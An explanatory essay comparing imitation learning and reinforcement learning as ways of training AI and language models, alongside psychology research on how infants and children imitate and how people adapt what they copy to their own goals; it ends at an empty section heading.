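# Imitation and reward as routes to intelligence, and whether imitation alone can capture human learning

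## What are imitation learning and reward-based learning?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a machine to act. In imitation learning, the machine learns to do what a demonstrator (a person or another system) did in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the machine tries different actions and learns which ones bring more reward over time. Reward is a number that scores what happened. Developers of today's language models use both methods. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes, whether copying people could ever produce something that learns as people do, and which is the safer foundation.

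People also copy, but loosely. Suppose a short apprentice watches a tall cook take a pot down from a high shelf, make soup in it and salt the soup. When her turn comes, she cannot reach the shelf, so she fetches a stool. If that pot is in the sink, she uses another of about the same size, because she understands that the pot was for soup. She adds less salt than he did because she dislikes salty food. She has learned the job from him but repeats few of his movements, adapting the rest to her physical limits, the pot's purpose and her own values. A machine that learned from the same cook would need some way to get each of these.

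### Policies, demonstrations and returns

Both kinds of training produce a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in each situation, or "state", s. When the apprentice faces the high shelf, the policy might give a probability of 0.9 to fetching the stool and 0.1 to asking for help. A demonstration records someone's behavior as a sequence of state-action pairs, such as reaching up when the shelf is overhead and walking to the stove when the pot is in hand.

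An agent receives rewards step by step, and the return is their total from a given step onwards. Researchers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), the source of that sum, also describes a toy world that is useful for comparing the two methods. The agent is either on hard ground or on sand, and it can move or stay. Moving off the hard ground works 80% of the time, while staying there carries a 10% chance of slipping onto the sand. There is food on the sand, and the only reward is +1 for each step spent staying there. The best policy is to get to the sand and remain. With γ at 0.9, that policy has an expected return of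 about 8.8 from the hard ground. Always staying put has an expected return of about 4.7, because the agent reaches the food only when it slips.

### What each method maximises

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a set of questions with known answers. For each recorded situation, the policy should give a high probability to what the demonstrator did next. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on ordering jobs in a schedule, writes this as a loss to minimise. Turned round, it amounts to:

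> maximise Σ log π(a | s), summed over every demonstrated pair (s, a)

The logarithm gives a larger penalty when the policy assigns a lower probability to the demonstrated action. If that probability is 0.9, the pair contributes about −0.1 to the sum. At 0.5 it contributes −0.7, and at 0.01 it contributes −4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether the soup was good. Course slides from the University of Washington trace deep imitation learning back to ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle from 1989.

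The objective in RL is:

> maximise E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], averaged over what happens when π itself chooses the actions

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E means the expected value. The main difference between the two objectives is that behaviour cloning sums over situations the demonstrator encountered, while RL averages over situations that the learner's own actions lead to. Some of those situations are bad, so the learner practises recovering from its mistakes. A clone gets no such practice, and its small errors can compound.

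Behaviour cloning also differs from RL in needing examples of good action instead of a score. In Santana's world, a clone of an agent that walks to the sand would learn to walk there without any information about food. A clone of an agent that never leaves the hard ground would learn to stay there too, and more demonstrations would only reinforce this. RL would eventually find the food without examples, at least by slipping onto the sand, but only because somebody had specified that food is worth +1. For soup or driving in traffic, specifying the reward may be the hardest part of the job.

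### Why predicting text is a form of imitation

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of mostly human text. Mathematically, this is imitation learning, though it doesn't look much like an apprentice watching a cook. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain the correspondence in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and taking the action adds that token to the end of the text. The training objective is then the behaviour-cloning sum given above.

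When a language model is trained on a recipe that includes "bring the soup to the boil", the words "bring the soup to the" are the situation, and "boil" is what the writer, as demonstrator, did in it. Training raises the probability of "boil" at that point, then repeats the process for the next token, across trillions of tokens. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2026) present a robot learner's task, predicting an action from an observation, as related to predicting a word from the words before it.

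The demonstrators are unusual, though, because there are so many of them, they disagree with each other, and most were not trying to teach. Their demonstrations are also written. A recipe, for example, contains what the cook wrote but not how the soup tasted when the cook decided it needed salt.

### The stages of training a language model

The textbook order has four stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, RL from human preferences, and RL on verifiable rewards.

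Pretraining is by far the largest stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one openly released model, whose developers pretrained it on 7.1 trillion tokens. They then trained it on about 100 billion more, weighted towards science and reasoning, in a step called mid-training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), mid-training is meant to prepare the model for RL by instilling habits, such as checking its work and backtracking, that reward can later strengthen.

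Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a question. So in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares the formulas for pretraining and fine-tuning, which are nearly identical except that fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the answer, given the prompt. Like pretraining, fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, but with better-chosen demonstrators. It works less well for qualities such as politeness and tone because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it is hard to name a single correct response to copy.

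People who cannot write the ideal answer can often still pick the better of two, and RL from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then use RL to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes InstructGPT, from 2022, as the central early case. On instruction-following tasks, people preferred its answers to those of much larger models without this training.

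RL on verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the developers chose this method over RLHF for the Mellum 2 models. Every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous check, so they did not need a reward model, whose noise could have dominated the training signal.

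In 2026, developers don't always follow the textbook order. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that they often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning or agent work. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained specialist models with fine-tuning and RL, then used on-policy distillation in place of its earlier mixed RL stage. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning, then RL, then distillation as the standard recipe. Imitation is therefore now used at both the start and the end of training, and at the end the model imitates a teacher that has itself learned from reward.

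Reward-based learning can also involve imitation. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons at length before it guesses the next token of ordinary text, and it receives a reward when the guess matches the actual token. The algorithm is reinforcement learning, but it rewards agreement with whoever wrote the text. For most arguments about imitation, the algorithm seems to matter less than whether the target comes from somebody's behaviour or from a judgement of how things turned out.

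### Copying the aim instead of the act

Inverse reinforcement learning, a middle way between the two, reverses ordinary RL by inferring a reward from behaviour. The reward represents what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and the learner can then pursue it by its own means. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out three algorithms for the problem. A few years later, *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where an expert can show what to do but would struggle to specify exactly how to weigh competing considerations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success with a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recordings, then used RL on the inferred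 reward to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

In the kitchen example, a strict clone of the tall cook would reach for the shelf and grasp nothing. An inverse-RL learner that had inferred the goal of getting a pot onto the stove could use the stool instead. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, makes the same point with backflips, which people, dogs and robots perform with very different bodies. Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it often still applies. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

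That is probably right for fetching pots and less so for dancing, where the movement is the whole point. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests choosing between behaviour cloning and inverse RL by asking which gives the most economical description of the behaviour. (That survey, like *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), treats both as kinds of imitation learning. The narrower usage, in which imitation means doing what the demonstrator did, makes the disagreements easier to follow.)

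A well-known difficulty with inverse RL is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The cook may have chosen that pot for its size, or because it was nearest. Even a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since it makes no action better than another. To narrow the possibilities, the learner needs further assumptions, commonly that the demonstrator acted optimally, which CeSIA considers too strong for humans.

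Inverse RL can account for the apprentice's limits, by having the learner use a stool, and for her grasp of the purpose. It can't account for her dislike of salt, because the cook's demonstration contains no information about it. Even if the learner recovers the cook's reward exactly, maximising that reward will mean salting the soup to his taste.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested what inverse RL adds for language models, using 4,000 example answers, half written for adults and half for children. For each audience, they trained a simple classifier to tell the examples from the model's own answers, using eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. They then used RL to reward the model for answers that resembled the examples. Leaving out ties, fine-tuning alone beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons,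 and fine-tuning followed by RL with this inferred reward beat it in 85.8%. Fine-tuning followed by directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores beat it in 73.8%. The examples therefore seem to have held information that the raw scores lacked about how to balance the features.

The inferred reward did worse without the fine-tuning stage, at 72.1%, which suggests that with this many examples it works better after cloning than instead of it. The result is modest because the model was small, another language model did the judging, and the example answers came from GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title.

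### Three questions that come apart

Arguments about imitation tend to confuse how people learn from one another with whether a machine trained only to imitate could come to do what the apprentice does. Psychologists and neuroscientists study the first question, often by watching what children copy and what they leave out. Computer scientists can study the second with proofs and experiments. The answer to the second could be yes even if people learn in some other way, because a system that predicted apprentices well enough would have to predict the stool. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues against imitation partly from how animals and children learn, but he needs a further argument to draw conclusions about machines from that evidence.

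Whether anyone should build machines that learn this way is a separate question, which depends on safety as well as on what works. The apprentice can salt the soup to her own taste because she is going to eat some of it. A machine that adjusted what it copied would need preferences to guide it, and someone would have to decide whose preferences to use.

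## How do people learn by watching others?

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that children first learn by imitation. Sutton disagreed. He said that when he watches infants, he sees them waving their hands and moving their eyes, and nobody gives them examples of which movements to make. In his view, animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trial and error, and "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". He pointed out that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school, and he thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

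Patel replied by citing Joseph Henrich, a Harvard professor who studies how knowledge builds up over generations. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. No one could work all of this out alone, so a young hunter has to copy the elders, perhaps with small adjustments. Sutton accepted this account, but he called such learning "a small thing on top" of prediction and trial and error. Both think people copy, but they disagree about how early copying starts and how much depends on it.

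"Imitation" has a broad sense and a narrow one, which requires copying the form of a movement. Suppose a girl sees her father turn on a tap with his elbow. If she copies him by using her own elbow, she has imitated him in the narrow sense. If she gets the same result with her hand, psychologists call it emulation. But she might have used her elbow even without seeing him do it, so researchers prefer to show two groups of children different methods and check whether each group favours the one it saw.

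### Do babies imitate?

Most of the evidence that imitation is inborn comes from Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist at the University of Washington. From the 1970s onwards he published experiments in which newborns, some less than an hour old, seemed to copy adults' facial gestures. Sceptics pointed out that babies stick out their tongues for many reasons, including excitement at seeing a face. Meltzoff and Williamson answer that newborns copy more than one gesture, and do so even after a delay, when no moving face is exciting them.

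In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested about 100 babies at four ages in their first weeks. They checked whether babies made a gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing a different one, and found no evidence of imitation for any of nine social gestures. Meltzoff and others objected that the team had shown the babies too many gestures and recorded their responses too briefly. But when Jacqueline Davis and colleagues pooled the published experiments in 2021, differences in method did not explain why some had found imitation and others had not. The laboratory mattered more, since a few laboratories tended to report large effects and most did not. Davis's team also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results.

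Jones reviewed the earlier evidence and concluded that infants do not imitate until their second year, and that they begin to copy different kinds of behaviour at different ages. Sutton, who asked Patel, "What about the first six months?", is therefore probably right that infants do not imitate that early.

If newborns can't imitate, children must acquire the ability later. To copy a smile, a baby has to connect the sight of it with the feeling of smiling, though she can't see her own face. *Imitation in infancy* (Ray and Heyes, 2011) challenges the long-accepted view that an inborn mechanism makes this connection. Heyes argues that babies learn it from seeing and performing an action at the same time. Adults often provide this experience by copying their babies' expressions.

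Experiments with adults give her some support. Watching someone move an index finger normally activates the muscles of the observer's own index finger. After researchers trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, the same sight activated the little finger's muscles more. This is what we would expect if the links between seeing and doing are learned, though an inborn matching mechanism could perhaps allow for it too.

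If Heyes's theory is right, children build imitation out of the kind of associative learning that Pavlov studied in dogs. Imitation would then not be a basic process, which supports Sutton's position in one respect. It could still be important, since people also have to learn to read, and a great deal of later learning depends on reading.

Sutton is also right that learning by watching differs from how engineers train machines to imitate. Behaviour cloning uses recorded pairs of situations and actions, but a child who watches her father sees his arm move and gets no record of the commands to his muscles. Patel later conceded in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that human imitation isn't like supervised learning in AI, but he still thought that how people pass on knowledge was closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning from scratch.

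Researchers have reported imitation in pigeons, quail, parrots and dogs, so Sutton's claim is too strong if he means that other animals never imitate. *Popperian Dogs* (2026) points out that a quail watching another quail peck a lever sees something very different from what it sees when it pecks the lever itself. But the dogs and parrots in these experiments lived closely with people, as did the chimpanzees that have given the clearest results. Claims about other primates are more doubtful. Japanese macaques wash potatoes, for example, but they may not have learned this by copying one another's movements. None of these animals copies nearly as much as people do.

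### Copying what someone meant to do

Toddlers can learn how to do something by watching someone try and fail to do it. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys he had built so that none of the children would have seen them before. Ten children watched an adult succeed with each toy, for example by pulling a dumbbell apart or pressing a button with a stick. Another ten watched the adult try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down beside the button, and he gave no sign in words or expression that anything had gone wrong. The other twenty children, as controls, saw neither the act nor an attempt at it.

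The children who had seen only failed attempts completed the acts about as often as those who had seen them done properly. A child who strictly copied the adult would have let a hand slip off a dumbbell. In a second experiment, children watched a mechanical device trace the same movements as the adult's hand, and they did not then produce the act. So the path of the movement wasn't enough to suggest the goal, though toddlers may also be less inclined to copy a machine.

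Knowing a demonstrator's goal also helps infants learn from a successful demonstration. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* describes a test of 70 infants aged 16 months, an age at which they don't spontaneously use a rake to fetch a distant toy. Some saw an adult pull in a toy car with the rake. Others first saw her reach for the car without success and say that she couldn't get it. *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, an editorial on this line of work, reports that infants were more likely to learn to use the tool when the adult had first shown what she wanted.

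An experiment published in 2002 by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király suggested that infants also consider why an adult chose one method over another. Meltzoff had earlier shown infants an adult who switched on a light-box by pressing it with his forehead. A week later, about two-thirds of the infants did the same, although they could have used their hands. Gergely's team wondered whether the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free and concluded that the head must offer some advantage.

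Gergely's team showed 14-month-olds an adult touching an object with her head. When the adult's hands rested on the table, 69% of the infants later used their heads too. When she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands, only 21% did. The team took this to mean that infants copy an odd method when the adult chose it freely, but not when she had no alternative. If so, the infants resemble the apprentice who doesn't stretch for the shelf because she can see that the cook reached it only by being tall.

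Markus Paulus and colleagues, however, proposed a simpler explanation in 2011, called motor resonance, in which infants copy an action when it matches something their own bodies can do. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, as the adult did in the hands-free version. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how Paulus's team separated posture from freedom of choice. In one condition the adult held her hands in the air, so that she was free to use them. In another she rested each hand on a ball on the table. Infants copied most when the adult's hands were on the table, whether or not they held balls. Buttelmann and Zmyj replied in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (2012) that this line of research was open to other interpretations.

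Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket might be distracting the infants. They tested 58 infants and first reproduced the original result: 71% copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 29% did when she was holding the blanket. For another group, she put the blanket on five minutes earlier and played ball with the infant by kicking. This made it even more obvious that her hands were occupied, so infants who were weighing her reasons should have copied her as rarely as before. But 73% used their heads, which fits the distraction explanation, since they had had time to get used to the blanket. Another test gave that explanation weaker support. When the adult's hands were free but there were red smiley faces on the table, the rate fell to 53%, but with only 15 infants in the group, the drop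 could have been chance.

Heimann and colleagues then tested 63 infants, some in a laboratory and others at home or in day care, and did not find the effect. Of the infants who could see the adult's hands, 46.2% copied the head touch, compared with 45.9% of those who saw her wrapped in a blanket. She did not shiver or say she was cold, so the infants may have missed the reason for the blanket. But the posture and distraction theories also predict less copying when a blanket covers the adult's hands, whether or not she gives a reason for it, so the result is awkward for all three theories.

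Beisert's team and at least one other have repeated the original finding, so the effect probably occurs under some conditions. In the other replication, it mostly disappeared when the adult neither spoke to the infant nor looked at her. It is still unclear whether one-year-olds weigh an adult's reasons. Every infant in the original experiment, in Beisert's experiment and in Heimann's laboratory group tried the lamp with a hand, including those who copied the head touch. They seem to have understood the goal and treated the strange method as something extra to try.

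### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy more than they need to. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) compared children aged 3 and 4 with 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary. Both groups watched a person use a metal tool to get a reward out of a box. She first removed a bolt from the top and pushed the tool into the hole beneath it, where it hit a barrier and did nothing. She then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out the reward.

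When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both parts of the demonstration. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, they tended to skip the top and go to the front. The children kept poking the tool into the top of both boxes. Copying unnecessary steps in this way is called overimitation, and it made the children less efficient than the chimpanzees on that task.

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) trained preschool children to spot unnecessary steps and praised them for getting it right. The children still copied an adult's unnecessary steps when they opened new puzzle objects, even after the experimenters told them not to do anything unnecessary. Lyons and his colleagues concluded that when a child sees an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object, she automatically takes the action to be part of how the object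 works.

Others think children copy needless steps because they want to be like the person they are watching, which *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (2025) describes as the affiliative account. Even infants seem to attach a social meaning to inefficient behaviour. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (2023) reports an experiment in which infants saw an onlooker watch two characters, one taking a direct path and the other a needlessly roundabout one. Infants expected the onlooker to approach the efficient character if it had only watched, but the inefficient one if it had copied both paths.

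Taking the same efficient path as someone else is weak evidence of copying, because anyone in a hurry would take it. Someone who repeats a pointless detour has probably done so because of the other person. This social explanation doesn't rule out Lyons's, because a child could copy one step to belong and another because she thinks it is necessary to make the box work.

Children go on copying in some cases where chimpanzees have enough information to stop. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, or emulated, while children often reproduced actions, or imitated. But *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* reports that chimpanzees can also pick up local traditions from one another. Chimpanzees failed in "ghost" experiments, in which parts of the apparatus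 moved with no demonstrator in sight. If they learned only about results, they should have succeeded without a demonstrator.

### When copying by rote pays

It is easy to see which steps are unnecessary when a box is transparent. Many things that children have to learn are more like the opaque box, and some involve steps with no physical purpose. For example, there is no mechanical reason to shake hands with the right hand, but a child who used a more efficient handshake would still be doing it wrong. Cristine Legare, a psychologist who studies ritual, distinguishes between learning a practical skill and learning a convention. *Effects of Joint Action Observation* cites evidence that children adjust how they copy depending on which they think they are learning. This makes some overimitation look more sensible, because a child who sees an adult tap a box three times before opening it may reasonably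 wonder whether the tapping is a convention.

Copying by rote can also help when a step has a purpose that nobody can see. The standard example is cassava, a root crop that contains cyanide. People in many parts of Africa and South America make it safe through a long sequence of cutting, soaking and drying, often with little idea why it works. Patel, in *Joseph Henrich*, asks how anyone could discover "the 10 steps" by trial and error.

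Henrich explains the difficulty in *The Secret of Our Success*. A cook might decide that boiling cassava is enough and skip the soaking. For some varieties, boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so the meal seems fine and she has saved hours of work. The remaining poison can take years to cause obvious harm, and by then she has no reason to connect the illness to the skipped step. In reinforcement learning terms, she is rewarded for dropping the step, and the penalty comes too late for her to learn from it. A cook who follows her mother's recipe exactly is better off, even if she doesn't understand it.

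Somebody must have discovered each step, but no single person had to discover them all. People make small changes, deliberately or by accident. If families that soak the roots longer are healthier, and their neighbours copy them, the better method can spread without anyone knowing why it is better. Henrich calls this process cultural evolution. In his interview with Sutton, Patel suggested that it might be compared to reinforcement learning, with trial and error happening across the whole culture. That seems a fair comparison, and it partly supports Sutton, since the knowledge did come from experience. But the experience was other people's, and the person who uses the knowledge could not have replaced it with her own.

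Patel's introduction to the Henrich interview mentions European explorers who starved in places where foragers had lived well for thousands of years. The explorers could predict events and try things out as well as anyone, but they had no elders to copy. They also lacked the foragers' years of practice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Still, the example is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view of copying as a "small thing on top" if he means that it makes only a small difference to what people can do. His view is more plausible if he means that copying evolved late and relies on older ways of learning.

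Luke Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, used a computer tournament to find out when copying is worthwhile. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for simulated agents in a world with 100 possible behaviours, each with a payoff that changed over time. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour to learn its payoff, observe another agent, or use a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. An agent that observed collected no payoff that round, and what it observed might contain errors.

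The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing others. It also gave less weight to older information, which made sense in a changing world. Copying did so well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so a copier chose from behaviours that others had already tested and kept. Even fairly indiscriminate copying therefore gave good results, whereas experimenting meant drawing at random from all possible behaviours, most of which were poor.

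The same reasoning suggests why a child might do well to copy adults without asking many questions, since adults have mostly stopped doing what doesn't work. But the tournament differs from human learning in two important ways. The simulated agents could see roughly how much a behaviour earned, whereas a child watching someone soak cassava can't see the illness it prevents. The agents could also perform a behaviour after spending a single move copying it, but people who watch a skilled craftsman usually can't yet do what he does.

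### How much is left to practice

Early humans, for example, made teardrop-shaped hand axes by striking flakes off a stone, and archaeologists have often treated them as a sign of emerging culture. Modern volunteers need hundreds of hours of practice to learn to make them. A good strike depends on the stone and on the place, direction and force of the blow. A beginner who exactly copied an expert's arm movements on a stone of a different shape would therefore probably ruin it.

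People may not need to copy actions even when they can. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2009) asked people, one after another in a chain, to fold paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible. The aeroplanes flew further as the chain went on, and improved about as much when people saw only their predecessors' finished aeroplanes as when they watched them being folded. Seeing the result was enough, as it would be for a learner who emulates. However, a paper aeroplane keeps its folds and anyone can see how far it flies, whereas nobody can tell from a finished plate of cassava how long the cook soaked it.

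Findings such as these have led some researchers to doubt that imitation in the narrow sense, copying movements, explains much of human technology. Heyes thinks it matters more for gestures and rituals, where meaning depends on the position of the body. A cassava cook has to follow the right steps in the right order, but it doesn't matter how she holds the knife. Her learning still counts as imitation in the broader sense AI researchers use.

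Practice can also change what a learner gets from watching. *Infant action understanding* (2024) reports that infants who had practised using a cane to reach a toy went on to copy the goal of an adult who used one. Infants who had not yet practised depended on whatever skill they already had. The two groups paid similar attention to the adult, which suggests that the practised infants understood more of what they saw. A novice stoneworker may likewise need a few months of practice before she starts to notice where an expert strikes the rock.

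## How do people fit what they copy to their own goals?

After seeing what someone else does, a learner must decide how much to change her own behavior. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed three main mechanisms for this, each with its own formula. The mechanisms differ most when the learner and the person she observes want different things.

Suppose the tall cook has left two pots of soup in the fridge, A and B, enough for several lunches. The apprentice picks one pot each day, and she doesn't know how salty either is. Mild soup is worth 1 to her and salty soup is worth 0. She thinks A has a 40% chance of being mild and B a 50% chance, so she values A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. Then she sees the cook, who made both soups, serve himself from A.

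### Three ways to use somebody else's choice

People don't always pick the option they value most, so researchers usually turn values into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For two options it is:

> P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

Q(A) is the value the learner puts on A, and β measures how consistently she picks the better option. When β is 5, the apprentice has a 38% chance of choosing A before she sees the cook do anything.

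In decision biasing, the cook's choice makes her more likely to choose A next time, but she values it no more than before:

> P(A) ← P(A) + α[1 − P(A)]

Here α is a rate between 0 and 1. When α is 0.2, her chance of choosing A rises from 38% to 50%. It falls back to 38% for the choice after that, unless she sees the cook take A again.

Value shaping applies the same correction to the value instead of the probability:

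> Q(A) ← Q(A) + α[1 − Q(A)]

With α at 0.2, the value of A rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, which is higher than B's. The apprentice has treated the cook's choice much as if she had eaten the soup and liked it. Her new preference lasts until her own experience changes it. If she saw him take A again, its value would rise to about 0.62.

The third mechanism is inverse reinforcement learning, here as a theory of what people do. The apprentice considers why the cook, who likes salt, would have taken pot A. If only one pot is salty he will take that one, and otherwise he will pick at random. She estimates a 30% chance that both are salty, a 30% chance that only A is, a 20% chance that only B is and a 20% chance that neither is. The chance that he takes A is therefore 55%, made up of 15% from the case where both are salty, 30% from the case where only A is and 10% from the case where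 neither is. A is mild only in the last of these three cases, so seeing him take A lowers her estimate of the chance that A is mild from 40% to 18% (10/55). B is mild in the last two, so her estimate for B rises from 50% to 73% (40/55).

If the cook had disliked salt as much as she does, the same choice would have pushed her estimates the other way.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Chance she picks A next | Chance the time after |
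|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 0.40 | 0.50 | 38% | 38% |
| Decision biasing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% | 38% |
| Value shaping | 0.52 | 0.50 | 52% | 52% |
| Inverse RL, cook shares her taste | 0.67 | 0.22 | 90% | 90% |
| Inverse RL, cook has the opposite taste | 0.18 | 0.73 | 6% | 6% |

(The last column assumes that she learns nothing from her first bowl.)

In a weaker form of inverse RL, a learner could infer how much the cook values each pot and then shift her own values towards his. She would still come to favour the salty soup, because she never uses what she has learned to judge the pots by her own goals.

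### Learning from someone with different tastes

In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017), Collette, Pauli and colleagues gave people a problem much like the one with the soup. Forty-three participants ranked ten foods. Then, in a brain scanner, they learned the food preferences of two other players, one with tastes close to their own and one with very different tastes. Participants believed they were watching real people on video, but a program made the choices.

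Each player chose repeatedly between slot machines, which dispensed the same three foods with different odds. Participants saw which machine the player chose but never which food came out. On a third of the trials they chose for themselves, again without seeing the result. The researchers had told them they would be asked to eat the food from one of these choices, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

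After watching the dissimilar player, participants picked the best machine for their own tastes about as often as they did after watching the similar player. But they chose their worst machine more often and the middle one less often.

Plain imitation of the dissimilar player would have led participants to the foods they liked least, so Collette's team let their imitation model partly or fully reverse the other player's values. Inverse RL still described the choices better for almost every participant. Its advantage was clearest for the middle machine. Reversing a ranking leaves the middle item in place, but a person might like her second food almost as much as her first, or hardly at all.

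Some of that advantage may come from the model's flexibility. A full inverse-RL calculation would have to consider every sequence of foods the player might have received, so the team used a shortcut. When the player chooses a machine, the shortcut shifts the estimated odds of what that machine gives towards foods he likes, and when he rejects one, towards foods he doesn't. The team fitted the size of these shifts to participants' choices, and they acknowledge that the fitted numbers could also capture differences in how much people liked each food.

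The brain scans give separate support. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about other minds, tracked what the machines were worth to each player rather than to the participant. Participants with a stronger signal of this kind for the dissimilar player also tended to choose better for themselves, though the correlation was moderate (0.39). People may therefore first work out what an option is worth to the demonstrator, and convert that into their own terms only when they have to choose.

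### Learning from someone who wants the same thing

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, found evidence for value shaping in a task where participants chose between two abstract symbols, one of which won a point more often than the other. Participants knew that each symbol was worth the same to both players, so differences in taste didn't matter. They saw the results of their own choices, and between turns they sometimes saw another player's choice but not its outcome. In the first two experiments, a computer secretly made the other player's choices. It picked the better symbol 80% of the time when acting as a skilled partner and 20% of the time when acting as an unskilled one.

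In the first experiment, 24 people watched both skilled and unskilled partners. Across both kinds of partner, the researchers estimated that a model that ignored the partner best described 45% of participants and value shaping best described 33%, so imitation had no clear lead. When they analysed the two separately, value shaping best described about 90% of people when the partner was skilled, but the model without imitation was clearly the best when the partner was unskilled. The second experiment, in which each of 44 people watched only one kind of partner, gave the same pattern. The third used data from an earlier study in which 302 people watched recorded choices by real players while the odds gradually changed. Value shaping was again the best model, though the researchers estimated that it described only about half of the participants.

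Decision biasing failed because the influence of an observed choice lasted too long. Participants sometimes had several turns in a row after watching, and if the observed choice had tilted only their next decision, its influence should have faded by the second turn. The best-fitting version of value shaping also lowered the value of the option that the partner did not choose. In the soup example, with −1 as the worst possible outcome, this would lower the value of B from 0.5 to 0.2 while raising A to 0.52.

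These results are compatible with Collette's. The inverse-RL model that was outperformed in Najar's experiments was the weaker form, in which the learner leans towards the demonstrator's values. Najar's participants could also learn from their own wins and losses, and had no reason to think about the other player's tastes. Collette's participants had just spent a session learning their demonstrators' tastes, and had no wins and losses of their own to learn from. Najar and colleagues suggest that people may use both methods, and work out what a demonstrator wants when they can learn only from demonstrations.

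If people learn by value shaping, they risk taking on other people's preferences as their own. An apprentice who saw the cook choose the salty soup often enough would come to choose it herself. Her own experience protects her against this. In all three experiments, people adjusted their values more after their own results than after someone else's choice, even when the other player was doing better.

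People also became choosier about whom they copied, which is surprising because they never saw the other player's results. Najar's team proposed that learners judge a demonstrator by how often he agrees with them. The rate α starts at 0, moves up each time the demonstrator picks the option the learner already prefers, and moves back down each time he picks the other one. Adding this rule improved the model's fit in the first two experiments. A learner can use the rule without a theory of the demonstrator's mind, but she would trust anyone who shared her mistakes. The rule may also be too weak to pick up small differences in skill. In the third experiment, where the gap in skill was narrower, people copied the better player more only if the researchers had told them the players' scores on an intelligence test.

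### Tastes that are similar but not the same

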